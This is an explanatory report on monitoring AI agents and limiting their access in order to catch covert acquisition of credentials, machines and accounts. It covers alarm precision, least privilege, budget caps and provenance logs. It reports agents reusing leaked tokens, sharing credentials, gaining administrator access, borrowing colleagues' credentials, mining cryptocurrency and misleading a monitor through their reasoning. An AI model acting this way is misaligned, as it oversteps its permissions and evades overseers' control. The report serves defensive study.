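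Automatic blocking dealt with 45 per cent of the alerts and left about 13,764 a day for a team of nine. If all nine had spent eight hours a day on nothing else, they would have had 19 seconds for each alert. Even with so many alerts, the network monitoring could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period. The centre runs an unusually open network for outside researchers, so its numbers may not apply to a company.

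Teams evidently keep working at a precision Axelsson thought intolerable, but they respond less well to alarms as a result. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a survey by the security vendor Vectra AI in which teams averaged 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67 per cent of them. In hospitals, where 85 to 99.4 per cent of alarms are invalid, staff respond measurably more slowly to real ones. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A new detection tool had recognised the malware, and analysts in Bangalore had passed the alarm to the security team in Minneapolis, which ignored it.

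The formula holds only if reviewers recognise every real case among the alarms, which is less plausible when 99 out of 100 alarms are false. A team that sets its false-alarm rate only by reviewers' available hours therefore risks overestimating how many real cases it will catch.

### Calls, sessions, identities and days

To interpret a false-alarm rate, one also needs to know what the monitor counts as an event. The table below applies a rate of 0.1 per cent to the same ten million sessions, counted in four ways. It assumes 50 calls per session and 20,000 identities that share the sessions evenly over a 30-day month. Each of the ten real cases is a single call by a different identity, and the monitor again detects nine of them.

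| What the monitor counts | Number a month | False alarms at 0.1% | Alarm precision | Activity behind each alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A call | 500 million | 500,000 | 0.002% | 1 call |
| A session | 10 million | 10,000 | 0.09% | 50 calls |
| One identity's day | 600,000 | 600 | 1.5% | About 17 sessions |
| One identity's month | 20,000 | 20 | 31% | 500 sessions |

The false alarms in every row cover the same 500,000 calls, although their number varies by a factor of 25,000. A reviewer has to search 500 sessions for each alarm at 31 per cent precision, which makes that figure less of an improvement over 0.002 per cent than it appears. Counting by identity saves work only if a reviewer can judge a month's activity faster as a whole than in separate parts. A daily or monthly count can also delay the alarm until the day or month ends.

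A low false-alarm rate is also harder to achieve for a session than for a single event, because the monitor has more chances to err. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a standard formula to calculate the effect. If a harmless session gives a monitor n independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability p, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 5 per cent rate per event becomes 40 per cent over ten events and 64 per cent over 20.

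In the running example, a false-alarm rate of one in a million per call becomes about one in 20,000 per session. The company then gets 500 false alarms a month, instead of the ten it would get if the rate of one in a million applied to whole sessions. But errors within a session may not be independent. If one harmless habit sets off all of a session's alarms, the rate per session can be as low as p, the rate per call. At worst it is n × p, where n is the number of calls in a session.

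Axelsson's example also depends on the unit. If the false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 applied to single records instead of groups of ten, the officer would get ten false alarms a day instead of one. If each came from a different harmless event, only two of the 12 suspicious events would be real intrusions, a precision of 17 per cent instead of 67. Axelsson acknowledges avoiding the question of what the right unit is.

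### Grouping related alarms

Grouping is more useful when it combines different kinds of evidence. Two weak signs can be strong evidence together if they rarely coincide in harmless work. Hugging Face discovered the compromise by connecting several signals. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) trained a model to combine weak alerts at an organisation with more than 50,000 employees. The model found all 592 attacks in the data, with two false positives. However, a system that works only from alerts cannot detect an attack that raised none.

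Grouping can also discard information. At the supercomputing centre, the monitoring tool merged scans by the same attacker into a single alert and left out the list of targets. Yang and colleagues could identify the targeted machine in only 52 per cent of the alerts, and had to search much larger connection logs for the others. Grouping by identity also mixes together the work of agents that share a credential, as OpenAI's agents all did when they logged in to the package server.

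A defender can also wait for more evidence before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long to wait for further signals about a user. In simulations, a simplified version of the paper's policy did better than common alternatives, including acting after a fixed number of alarms. But waiting is risky when agents work quickly. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents were reading 956 secrets within three hours of the first alert. A company could, for example, limit an agent's requests while deciding whether to stop it.

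### Ranking instead of a fixed threshold

Many monitors score each event and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but also catches fewer real cases. Reviewers can instead check events in order, starting with the highest score, until they run out of time.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a ranking that combines an alert's severity with its context. An alert scores higher if, for example, several different rules have fired on the same machine at about the same time. The dataset with the lowest proportion of true alerts had 44 true and 9,142 false. The top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of the 44, compared with an average of 28.6 when the researchers ranked by severity alone. At ten minutes an alert, reviewing only that tenth would have taken 153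 hours, instead of 1,531 for every alert, though about 95 per cent of the alerts reviewed would still have been false.

The method is simple and needs no training data, but these figures are probably optimistic for live monitoring because the default version scores an alert partly by the alerts that follow it. Uetz and colleagues report an average AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, of 0.92 across eight datasets. The average fell to 0.75 when the method could use only earlier alerts. Covert acquisition may also consist of a single odd request, with no other alerts around it to raise its score.

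A monitor with a high AUROC may still fail at a threshold that produces few enough false alarms for a company to handle. One of Gao's monitors reads a model's internal activity to predict whether an agent will follow malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, it detected none of 38 real cases. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a company looking for rare events needs the few highest scores to be right. Gao considers the test slightly too small, since the plan called for at least 40 real cases. Gao's formula requires about three million independent harmless sessions to certify a false-alarm rate of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence.

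Precision figures from benchmarks can also be misleading. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that benchmarks contain a far higher share of misuse than real traffic, which inflates precision. It also notes that if a monitor gives its highest possible score to 1 per cent of harmless sessions, any threshold that allows alarms will produce a false-alarm rate of at least 1 per cent. Ranking sessions by score does not solve this, because reviewers cannot tell which of the tied sessions to read first.

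### Adding another stage of review

A company can also send the monitor's alarms to another reviewer, often an AI model, before a person sees them. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the ten million sessions, and the reviewer wrongly upholds 1 per cent of those alarms. The reviewer then cuts the false alarms from 10,000 to 100, a combined rate of 1 in 100,000. If each stage detects 90 per cent of the real cases that reach it, the two together detect 81 per cent, or about eight of the ten real cases.

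The 1 per cent has to be measured on the monitor's alarms rather than on ordinary sessions, because the harmless sessions it flags are the ones that look most suspicious. If the reviewer relies on the same clues as the monitor, it will tend to make the same mistakes. If it upheld half the false alarms, 5,000 would remain, and checking them would take more than 800 hours. A list of approved changes would help more than a second model's opinion on the same log entry.

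In Anthropic's tests, one of its monitoring pipelines flagged only about 1 per cent of Claude Mythos 5's actions in the incident with the malicious package, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the share rose to about 50 per cent. Another reviewer reading the same reasoning might reach the same conclusion. A later stage also cannot catch a case that never reaches it, such as the January incident that Anthropic's July search missed.

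### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

The wider search that followed first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 per cent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again, spread over seven runs, and no others of similar or worse severity. Those seven runs amount to about one in 69 million of the transcripts scanned and one in 1.3 million of those Claude reviewed.

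The 1.9 per cent is not a false-alarm rate for misconduct, because the first stage looked for signs of internet access, and a transcript can contain a web address without the agent having done anything wrong. Calculating that rate would require the number of harmless transcripts that Claude flagged as serious, which Anthropic does not give. The figure of one in 69 million is also not a base rate for company traffic, since the transcripts came largely from training and evaluation and the search counted only serious cases.

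Automated review made a search of this size practical. At ten minutes a transcript, people would have needed about 1.5 million hours to read all 9.2 million, or 800 full-time reviewers for a year. The first stage can be broad when a machine checks its results, because most false alarms then use computing time instead of a person's attention.

### The cost of automated review

In ordinary security work, the savings are less certain. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) modelled the costs of using language models in security operations centres, including the time people spend checking the output and redoing faulty work. Most of the set-ups it examined lost money. The profitable ones had low initial costs and used highly accurate models through a paid service. But the study compares models with analysts doing the same work, and no company would have paid analysts to read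 9.2 million transcripts.

It is also unclear how reliably models can investigate alerts on their own. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a model starts with one alert and must search a live store of security records for evidence, as an analyst would. An earlier test of alert review gave the model a selected piece of evidence with each alert, so success on that test is weak evidence that a model can find the record that explains a suspicious request.

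All these methods deal with alarms after the monitor has raised them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a paper on designing detection rules, repeats the criticism that machine-learning tools for sorting alerts are "end of pipe" solutions. More specific rules would produce fewer false alarms. A company that runs its own agents can also limit their permissions, so fewer of their harmless requests resemble covert acquisition.

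## Limiting what agents may request

Restricting permissions comes before anomaly detection because it makes violations easier to find. When an agent has no legitimate reason to issue access keys and the cloud service refuses every attempt, each attempt breaks a rule. A search of the audit log for refused requests will find it without a baseline or an anomaly score. If the agent could issue keys freely, someone would have to work out which ones were suspicious.

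Suppose the web shop's coding agent shares a role with the company's maintenance scripts and with engineers who run load tests, and the company then gives the agent a narrow role of its own. The counts in the table are invented.

| Request | Harmless requests a month under the shared role | Harmless attempts a month under the agent's own role |
|---|---|---|
| Issue an access key | 400 | 2 |
| Start a large machine | 60 | 1 |
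| Read a key other than the agent's two | 900 | 5 |
| Start a small test machine | 2,000 | 2,000 |

If the agent tries to issue one unauthorised key in a month, that request is one of 401 under the shared role but one of three under the narrow role, where the service refuses it. The few remaining harmless attempts are mistakes, such as a script that still uses the old role, and a reviewer can check all eight in an hour or two.

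Most of the other requests are still made, but by the scripts and engineers under other identities. Those identities also need watching, though a script that replaces keys on a schedule is far more predictable than an agent. The restriction doesn't affect the 2,000 small machines, because the agent needs them, so one that it starts for the wrong purpose is as hard to detect as before.

### A separate identity for each agent and task

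The shop can give its agent a narrow role only if the agent has its own identity. A separate identity lets a company limit one agent without breaking other programs, although it doesn't block anything by itself. Errico and colleagues describe organisations where everyone shares one token. Every action then appears in the log under the same name, one compromised computer exposes everyone, and replacing the token means updating every user's configuration.

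Shared identities are nevertheless common. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports a survey in which 43 per cent of organisations ran agents under shared or generic service accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68 per cent in the same survey could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's.

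*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines tool servers that obtain authorisation once and store the resulting credentials. If such a server does not check who is calling, any agent that can reach it can use the stored access, however carefully the company has separated the agents' identities.

The added burden is mostly administrative, since somebody has to create, track and retire all these identities. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 21 per cent of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents. An identity tied to a single task shows which task a new machine belongs to, but the monitor still has to judge whether the task required that machine.

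### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving an identity only the permissions its job requires. For agents, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the principle at several levels: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what values the agent may pass to it, how much data comes back, and how much authority a helper agent inherits. The shop could replace a general "start a machine" tool with one that starts a small test machine and offers no choice of size.

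Permissions can also grow without anyone deciding to extend them. Errico and colleagues point out that almost all applications that connect agents to tool servers automatically enable any new tools a server adds. They recommend a list of approved tools, with a visible notice when an agent tries to use anything else.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much access least privilege can remove and how much work it disrupts. Noyan used tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 permissions, and counted high-risk permissions three times as much as low-risk ones. Compared with granting everything, limits based on the department's role removed 27.9 per cent of the weighted permissions. Adding a small language model that predicted the permissions each task needed from its description raised this to 84.4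 per cent.

But 23 per cent of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should keep that figure below 10 per cent and reach a set level of precision, and no configuration met both conditions. In the same job, Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a necessary permission in 11 per cent of tasks, against 21 per cent for the smaller model at the same settings, but granted an unnecessary one in 42 per cent, against 23 per cent. The 84.4 per cent figure also slightly overstates the method's success, because it counts needed permissions among those removed.

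A company can forbid single permissions and also combinations of them, such as reading a database and sending web requests in the same task. When Noyan applied rules against combinations to a department's whole role before work began, the rules blocked 6 to 31 per cent of legitimate tasks in three departments. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both permissions. A rule that acted only when an agent tried to use the second one should have let those 56 through, though Noyan did not test this.

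### The case for broad permissions

Agents are useful because they can work out what a job requires, and nobody can list in advance all the permissions they will need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository. The task requires two read-only tools, but an ordinary access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. A token that only allowed it to read that one repository would be much safer, but the assistant couldn't use it to fix a failing build if the user asked for that next.

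Noyan's 23 per cent suggests that this objection is partly right, but it does not justify the broad access that is now usual, most of which goes unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's finding that identities across several clouds used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skills, which are packages that extend what an agent can do, and confirmed excess privilege in 6,590 of them. Managers may not know how much access their own agents have. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 94 per cent of 202 IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary, while 33 per cent said they enforced least privilege.

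Granting an agent broad access and relying on it to use that access sparingly is a poor substitute for a limit, because its restraint can weaken when a task goes badly. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on simulated tasks, 544 in all. Each task offered three narrow tools and three powerful ones, and any one of the six could do the job. Six of the models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30 per cent of cases, and infrastructure tasks were among the worst. Temporary errors in the narrow tools made the problem worse. When these occurred, GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool at once in five cases and turned to one after trying two narrow tools in 35. Claude 4.6 Sonnet used a powerful tool unnecessarily in only 7.1 per cent of infrastructure tasks, and newer models may do better still. However, OpenAI's agents also looked for other access when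 they were stuck.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise in which the agent starts with few permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner has set. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills gradually. Permission to read might use 1 unit, to write 3 and to administer 9. The system multiplies these amounts by a factor that rises as the session approaches a dangerous combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. If the session has a fraction φ of the combination, the factor is 1/(1 − φ), which gives 1.5 for one of the three elements and 3 for two. The system always refuses the third, however much budget remains. An agent that exhausts its budget has to ask its owner. A monitor could examine these appeals, which would be much rarer than individual permission requests. Nobody has yet shown how well this works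 in practice.

### Short-lived credentials

A credential that expires after an hour is of little use to someone who finds it in a file a month later. But IDSA's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* reports that every organisation in its survey used persistent credentials for agents, and only 45 per cent used any short-lived ones.

A credential's lifetime has to be short compared with the time an agent needs to do damage. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which an agent mentioned that its AWS key would expire the following week. The agent ran up a bill of more than $6,500 long before then.

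Expiring credentials interrupt long jobs, so the company needs a reliable way to renew them. Otherwise, expiry may encourage agents to get access in other ways, which the company wants to prevent. In Lim and Neo's test, agents borrowed a colleague's credential after their own had stopped working. An administrator account or running machine that an agent has created can also outlast the credential used to create it, so a monitor still has to look for resources that remain after a task ends.

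### Brokers that keep the key

A broker is a service that holds a key and performs actions on an agent's behalf. The shop's agent would ask the broker to publish some code, and the broker would check the request and use the repository key itself. Because the agent never sees the key, it cannot copy it or use it from another machine. Project Navi proposed this kind of arrangement in a response to a NIST consultation on agent identity, with an untrusted agent, a broker and a separate program that has the privileges.

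The company has to define each action in advance, and an agent that needs an unlisted one must wait. The broker also becomes a valuable target because it holds so many keys. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI gateways, which pass requests to AI models. The intruders harvested credentials and mined cryptocurrency. A broker therefore needs its own monitoring. It also cannot prevent an agent from requesting a permitted action for the wrong reason.

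### Limits on machines, destinations and new resources

Cloud customers can forbid whole families of machines in an account. For the shop, a rule against large machines would stop most expensive mistakes, but it would also stop a legitimate load test before a big sale. The shop would also need to limit the number of machines, because many small ones can add up to the capacity of a large one. Neither limit helps when an agent misuses capacity it already has, as Alibaba's ROME did by mining cryptocurrency on the processors used to train it.

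A list of approved network destinations keeps an agent from reaching most outside services, including those where it might open an account, but it also keeps the agent from reading documentation or installing packages from unlisted sites. Errico and colleagues warn that isolation gives limited protection when an agent can use several tool servers, because these may connect networks the company meant to keep separate. OpenAI's agents got out through an internal package server they had good reason to use. Traffic to approved destinations therefore still needs monitoring.

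Human approval for new resources comes closest to addressing purpose, because an approver can ask what a machine is for. It also means that somebody responsible knows about the acquisition, so it is no longer covert. But at one minute each, approving the shop's 2,000 small machines would take 33 hours a month, and the agent would spend much of its time waiting. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users accepted 93 per cent of their coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts may have been reasonable, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) nevertheless lists approval fatigue among the known weaknesses of permission systems, along with users' tendency to grant too much. Approval is better reserved for rare, important requests, such as the occasional large machine, while fixed limits cover the small ones.

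### Runaway bills and late alerts

The agent Lan Tian described was supposed to scan DN42, a hobbyist network, and its operator had given it full access to an AWS account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, the agent chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, added load balancers, and deployed the setup repeatedly. DN42 users estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The operator noticed a day later, when a $6,531.30 charge reached their card. AWS eventually reduced the charge to $1,894.

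InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and received a $14,000 charge in a single day. Attackers had taken permanent keys from one of its machines and used them to run Claude models. The agency's own application needed only a cheap model, but the keys gave access to all of them. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a third case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. A financial company's accounting agent repeatedly tried to repair a corrupted value, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000.

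Only the agency's case was clearly unauthorised acquisition. The other two agents spent money through permissions that nobody had limited, but their cases show that billing alerts are little use against such fast spending. Alerts arrive late because the cloud provider first has to turn usage into charges. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns customers that spending may pass the threshold before they are notified. The audit log, by contrast, records the start of a machine within minutes.

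Tobias Schmidt, the consultant who publicised the agency's case, therefore recommends blocking expensive machines, setting an alert on the log entry for any large machine that still starts, and keeping budgets as a last resort. InfoQ also recommends a separate account for each agent workload and keys restricted to the models an application uses. It argues that these controls would have blocked the requests behind both incidents. That is convincing for DN42, but in the agency's case a thief with a key restricted to its cheap model could still have run up charges, though probably much smaller ones.

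Providers have since introduced caps that stop spending instead of reporting it. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, announced one in July that acts on AI services within minutes. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists only four eligible services, which do not include ordinary virtual machines. Running machines and storage continue to cost money, and customers pay for any excess that builds up before the cap takes effect. AWS followed in September with a monthly limit that pauses an entire project, so far for a limited number of customers. Customers can also have AWS block new machines about seven days before a project would reach its limit.

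Willison (2026) argues in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* that hard budget caps should be the default. He expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise $10,000 bill, though some may object that a cap can take down a live service. The shop can avoid this trade-off by putting its agent's test machines in a separate project, where a pause would not affect customers.

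Even a bill that arrived instantly would not show free resources, such as most new keys and trial accounts, or resources charged to another organisation. OpenAI could not have learned from its own cloud bill that its agents were using Hugging Face tokens, and the agency's attackers presumably received no bill.

### Checks by outside providers

When an agent uses resources outside its operator's accounts, the operator's limits may not apply, and the outside provider has to do the checking. Providers can verify customers' identities before opening accounts for them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to do this for foreign customers. Verification works best when all the providers of a resource require it, since an agent can otherwise look for one that doesn't, as Claude Mythos 5 did to get its email account. Verification takes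 honest customers' time and reduces their privacy, and although it identifies the customer, it doesn't show whether a person or an agent is using the account.

DN42's volunteers made a simple check of their own. When the agent asked them to register it because it could not write code without its user's permission, they told it to ask its owner. They later banned it and restricted the network to real people. However, this agent had introduced itself as an AI, and one that hadn't would have been harder to exclude.

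Verification at sign-up doesn't stop an agent from using somebody else's key, so providers also search for leaked keys. GitHub scans public repositories for text that matches the key formats of participating services. It reports matches to the relevant service, which can revoke the key or warn its owner. Automatic revocation is faster than a warning but can break a program that depends on the key. AWS leaves an exposed key active but blocks selected actions, such as starting machines, while the owner replaces it.

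This kind of scanning might have disabled the exposed Hugging Face tokens before OpenAI's agents found them. It would not have helped the agency, whose keys came from a private machine. Scanners also miss keys in unfamiliar formats or in places they do not search. Once a key is revoked, further attempts to use it appear in the issuing service's log as refused requests.

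## Logs that link each action to an agent and a task

Narrow permissions do not help distinguish between the requests an agent is allowed to make. The web shop's coding agent, for example, starts 2,000 small test machines each month. Finding one that serves some other purpose requires knowing which task led to each request.

Existing audit systems often capture isolated events without consistently recording who delegated the work, what the user wanted or how the authorisation changed along the way, according to *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A provenance record links each action to this information.

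### Events as a graph

A provenance graph represents people, tasks, agents, processes (running programs), files, keys and requests as nodes. Its edges run from causes to effects. For example, the edges might show that a task started a session, the session called a tool, the tool launched a process, the process sent a request, and the request created a key. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) distinguishes structured logs, which record typed events, from execution graphs, which connect them.

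Software can draw many of these edges by fixed rules. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) uses four, which link stored data to any later read of it, an identifier returned by one tool to any later call that contains it, a model's message to all the tool calls in it, and each call to its result. The identifier rule suits keys because most services log the identifier of the key a caller presents. The stored-data rule would have linked some of OpenAI's agents, because one agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials on the message board and others read them in otherwise unrelated sessions.

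### Two identical requests for a key

Suppose the shop also runs a maintenance agent that replaces expiring keys and repairs failed backups, so its role must allow it to issue keys. It issues two on the same day. Both log entries show the same agent, server, action, requested permissions and result, and differ only in the time and the new key's identifier.

| Step | Publishing key | Spare key |
|---|---|---|
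| Person and task | An engineer approved the replacement of an expiring key | An engineer asked for a repair to the nightly backup |
| Session and tool call | The agent ran the shop's key-replacement script | The agent ran a script it had just written |
| Request | Issue a key | Issue a key |
| Where the key went | The shop's store for secrets | A file in the agent's working folder |
| Later uses | The publishing program uses it every night | Another session used it to start three machines |

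A backward trace starts at a key and follows the edges from effect to cause until it reaches a task and a person. Tracing the publishing key leads to a task that required a new key. Tracing the spare key leads to a backup repair, which might also have required a new key if the old backup key had expired.

A forward trace shows where the key was used. The backup program never used the spare key, but an unrelated session started machines with it, which makes the innocent explanation unlikely. The trace also gives responders a list of machines to inspect.

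Reviewers still have to judge whether a task justified a key, but the graph reduces how often they need to. If the shop issues 400 keys a month and 390 trace back to an approved replacement, reviewers can concentrate on the other ten.

### Four logs to join

No single log contains the whole path from the engineer to the three machines.

| Log | What it shows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tool calls | The task, the session, each call and the reported result | Whether the command really ran, and what else it started |
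| The operating system | Processes, files and network connections | Which agent or task was behind a process |
| The network gateway | Destinations, times and sometimes the content of requests | What led to a request, and what the receiving service did with it |
| The cloud control plane | The identity, the action and the new resource | The task behind the request |

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes the gap between the agent's log and the operating system's. A command in the agent's log does not prove that the program ran, and the operating system's record of a program connecting to an outside address does not show which agent requested the connection. Some monitoring works with less information, such as the detector in *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), which uses tool calls collected at a gateway, without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

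Since the July incident, OpenAI has been building a common monitoring baseline for its research systems that covers identity, networks and the control plane. It is also adding sensors to individual machines and extending its monitoring of agents' transcripts. Together these cover all four rows, but OpenAI does not say how it will join them.

### Shared identifiers and clocks

The most reliable way to join logs is to record the same task identifier in each one. The shop could number each task, attach the number to the session and to every process the session starts, and issue a temporary credential with the number in its name. The control plane logs the name of the credential's holder, so the task number would appear in the cloud log.

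In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes an invented case in which such an identifier is missing. A firm's agent emails attachments, and a person must approve each recipient and file beforehand. The agent, the server that issues approvals and the mail gateway each keep a log. All three logs agree about one email, but the agent's entry for another has no identifier linking it to an approval, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao concludes that nobody can tell whether the second email was authorised, and that reporting a violation would be wrong.

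Without a shared identifier, investigators often match events by time. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) links a model's response to system events that follow within 100 to 500 milliseconds. It also checks which process started which, and looks for matching file names, addresses or commands. On one machine, that combination can greatly reduce the number of possible matches. Time alone is much weaker evidence across a company. In the earlier example, 500 million calls a month averages 193 a second, so a half-second window contains almost 100 calls. If two machines' clocks differ by a second, the right call may not be in the window at all, so machines need synchronised clocks and the logs need a common time standard such as UTC.

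Wong and Chen's system links a command to a process only if exactly one process fits within a time window, which is at most three seconds by default. If several fit, it leaves the link out, because a wrong link could attribute one agent's action to another. The system could still link a command to the wrong process when the researchers removed the true process from the record and left one similar process.

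The portable version of the system takes periodic snapshots, so it can easily miss short-lived processes. When processes lasted about 16 milliseconds, it recorded 18 of 30 with a snapshot every 20 milliseconds and none of 30 with a snapshot every half second. A process's absence from such a log is therefore weak evidence that it didn't run.

### From a person to an agent to a sub-agent

An engineer may ask the shop's coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent may hand the tests to a sub-agent. If the sub-agent then requests a machine, investigators should be able to trace the request back through both agents to the engineer. Each handover needs its own record of who delegated the work, to whom, for which task, with what permissions and until when. The operating system cannot supply this record, since a sub-agent may run in the same process as its parent.

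Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that each agent have exactly one identifier and a credential cryptographically tied to it. When the agent acts for somebody, the audit trail would also name that person. They call permanent API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity because the keys do not identify who is using them. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted this draft and replaced it with its own.

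According to API Evangelist, an audit record must include the agent's identifier, the person it acts for, the resource, the decision and an identifier that links it to related records. Zhao points out that the working group's minimum fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. The shop should therefore also log details such as the size of a new machine and the permissions of a new key.

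The reliability of an approval record also depends on which system wrote it. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation of an email, but the agent's own interface wrote that entry, and the approval server has no matching permission. Under the working group's draft, a confirmation click like this is not an authorisation by itself.

*Agent Auditing Architecture* proposes that every participant write its own records and pass the audit context along with each request. It builds on existing standards such as Token Exchange, which lets a server issue a token that names both a person and the program acting for them. Zhao leaves responsibility across chains of delegating agents to future work.

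### One credential for many agents

OpenAI's package server, Artifactory, had no such chain because many research workloads logged in with the same credential, by design. The name on a request could show that it came from one of these workloads, but not which one. The agents used the shared credential to build their first message board, without exploiting any flaw. The agents who obtained administrator access in June also started from that credential.

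OpenAI lists insufficient attribution among the risks that the environment's controls were meant to address, but a shared login made attribution harder. An investigator who finds a suspicious entry under a shared name has to match times and addresses with separate records of the runs, much as Alibaba's researchers did with ROME's mining traffic.

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, but its timeline shows that on 9 July the rebuilt server issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year. An anonymous token is even less useful for attribution than a shared credential, because it does not even identify a group of users.

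Separate credentials don't reliably show which agent acted if agents can copy them. OpenAI's agents posted the credentials they found so that other agents could use them, after which the name on a key no longer identified its user. Kasselman and colleagues propose tying each credential to a private key and giving the language model no access to any credentials. The broker described earlier serves a similar purpose.

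In Zhao's email case, the mail gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log contained only three. The agent might have sent the fourth through a route that wasn't logged, the log might have lost an entry, or a person might have used the same account. The firm could have ruled out the last explanation by giving the agent a separate account.

### What collection costs

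Provenance systems are older than AI agents. The PROV model, a general vocabulary from the web standards body W3C, describes entities, the activities that use or produce them, and the agents responsible, which can be people or programs. Whole-system provenance records this kind of information across an entire computer. PASS built provenance tracking into storage, while Hi-Fi and CamFlow record dependencies among processes and files in Linux. These systems capture what a process did, but they don't represent sub-agents or tool calls. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) adds agents' tool and model calls to the W3C model and stores them in the same database as records of the rest of the workflow.

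Two systems for agents have published measurements of their running costs.

| System and test | Time without recording | Time with recording | Increase | Data stored per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight, exploring a code repository | 128.0 s | 132.3 s | 3.4% | Not reported |
| AgentSight, writing code | 22.5 s | 23.6 s | 4.9% | Not reported |
| AgentSight, compiling a repository | 92.4 s | 92.7 s | 0.4% | Not reported |
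| ExecWeave, small workload | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 409% | 1.0 MiB |
| ExecWeave, medium workload | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85% | 5.5 MiB |
| ExecWeave, long workload | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62% | 12.4 MiB |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the tests differ. Zheng and colleagues timed a real coding agent, which probably spent much of its time waiting for the model. Wong and Chen timed programs that did little but write files and start other programs, and they included the time the recorder took to start and finish. ExecWeave added between 0.4 and 2.6 seconds. AgentSight also filters out events from unrelated programs in the operating system's kernel, before they reach the recorder. AgentSight's figures rest on only three runs of each task, so the difference between 0.4 and 3.4 per cent may not mean much.

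Storage could be the larger expense. At ExecWeave's rates, the company with ten million sessions a month would store roughly 10 to 130 terabytes of new data every month. Each test run took less than seven seconds, so longer real sessions could produce far more.

Combining events reduces the log volume. In one AgentSight test, a web page tricked an agent into sending out a system file, and the software merged 521 events into 37. ExecWeave can record 17 openings of the same file as one graph edge with a count of 17. Building the graph is comparatively fast, taking about 0.6 seconds for 50,000 events in Wong and Chen's test, although those events concerned only 10,000 different resources. A company could reduce the volume further by recording full detail only for agents that can issue keys, start machines or reach the internet.

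### Records an agent cannot rewrite

A provenance graph is useful only if the agent cannot change the logs behind it. Tamper-evident logs typically rely on hashes, short fingerprints calculated from data. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), every row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. If somebody edits or deletes a row, the hashes no longer match. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the history of this method from Haber and Stornetta's linked time stamps to Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites.

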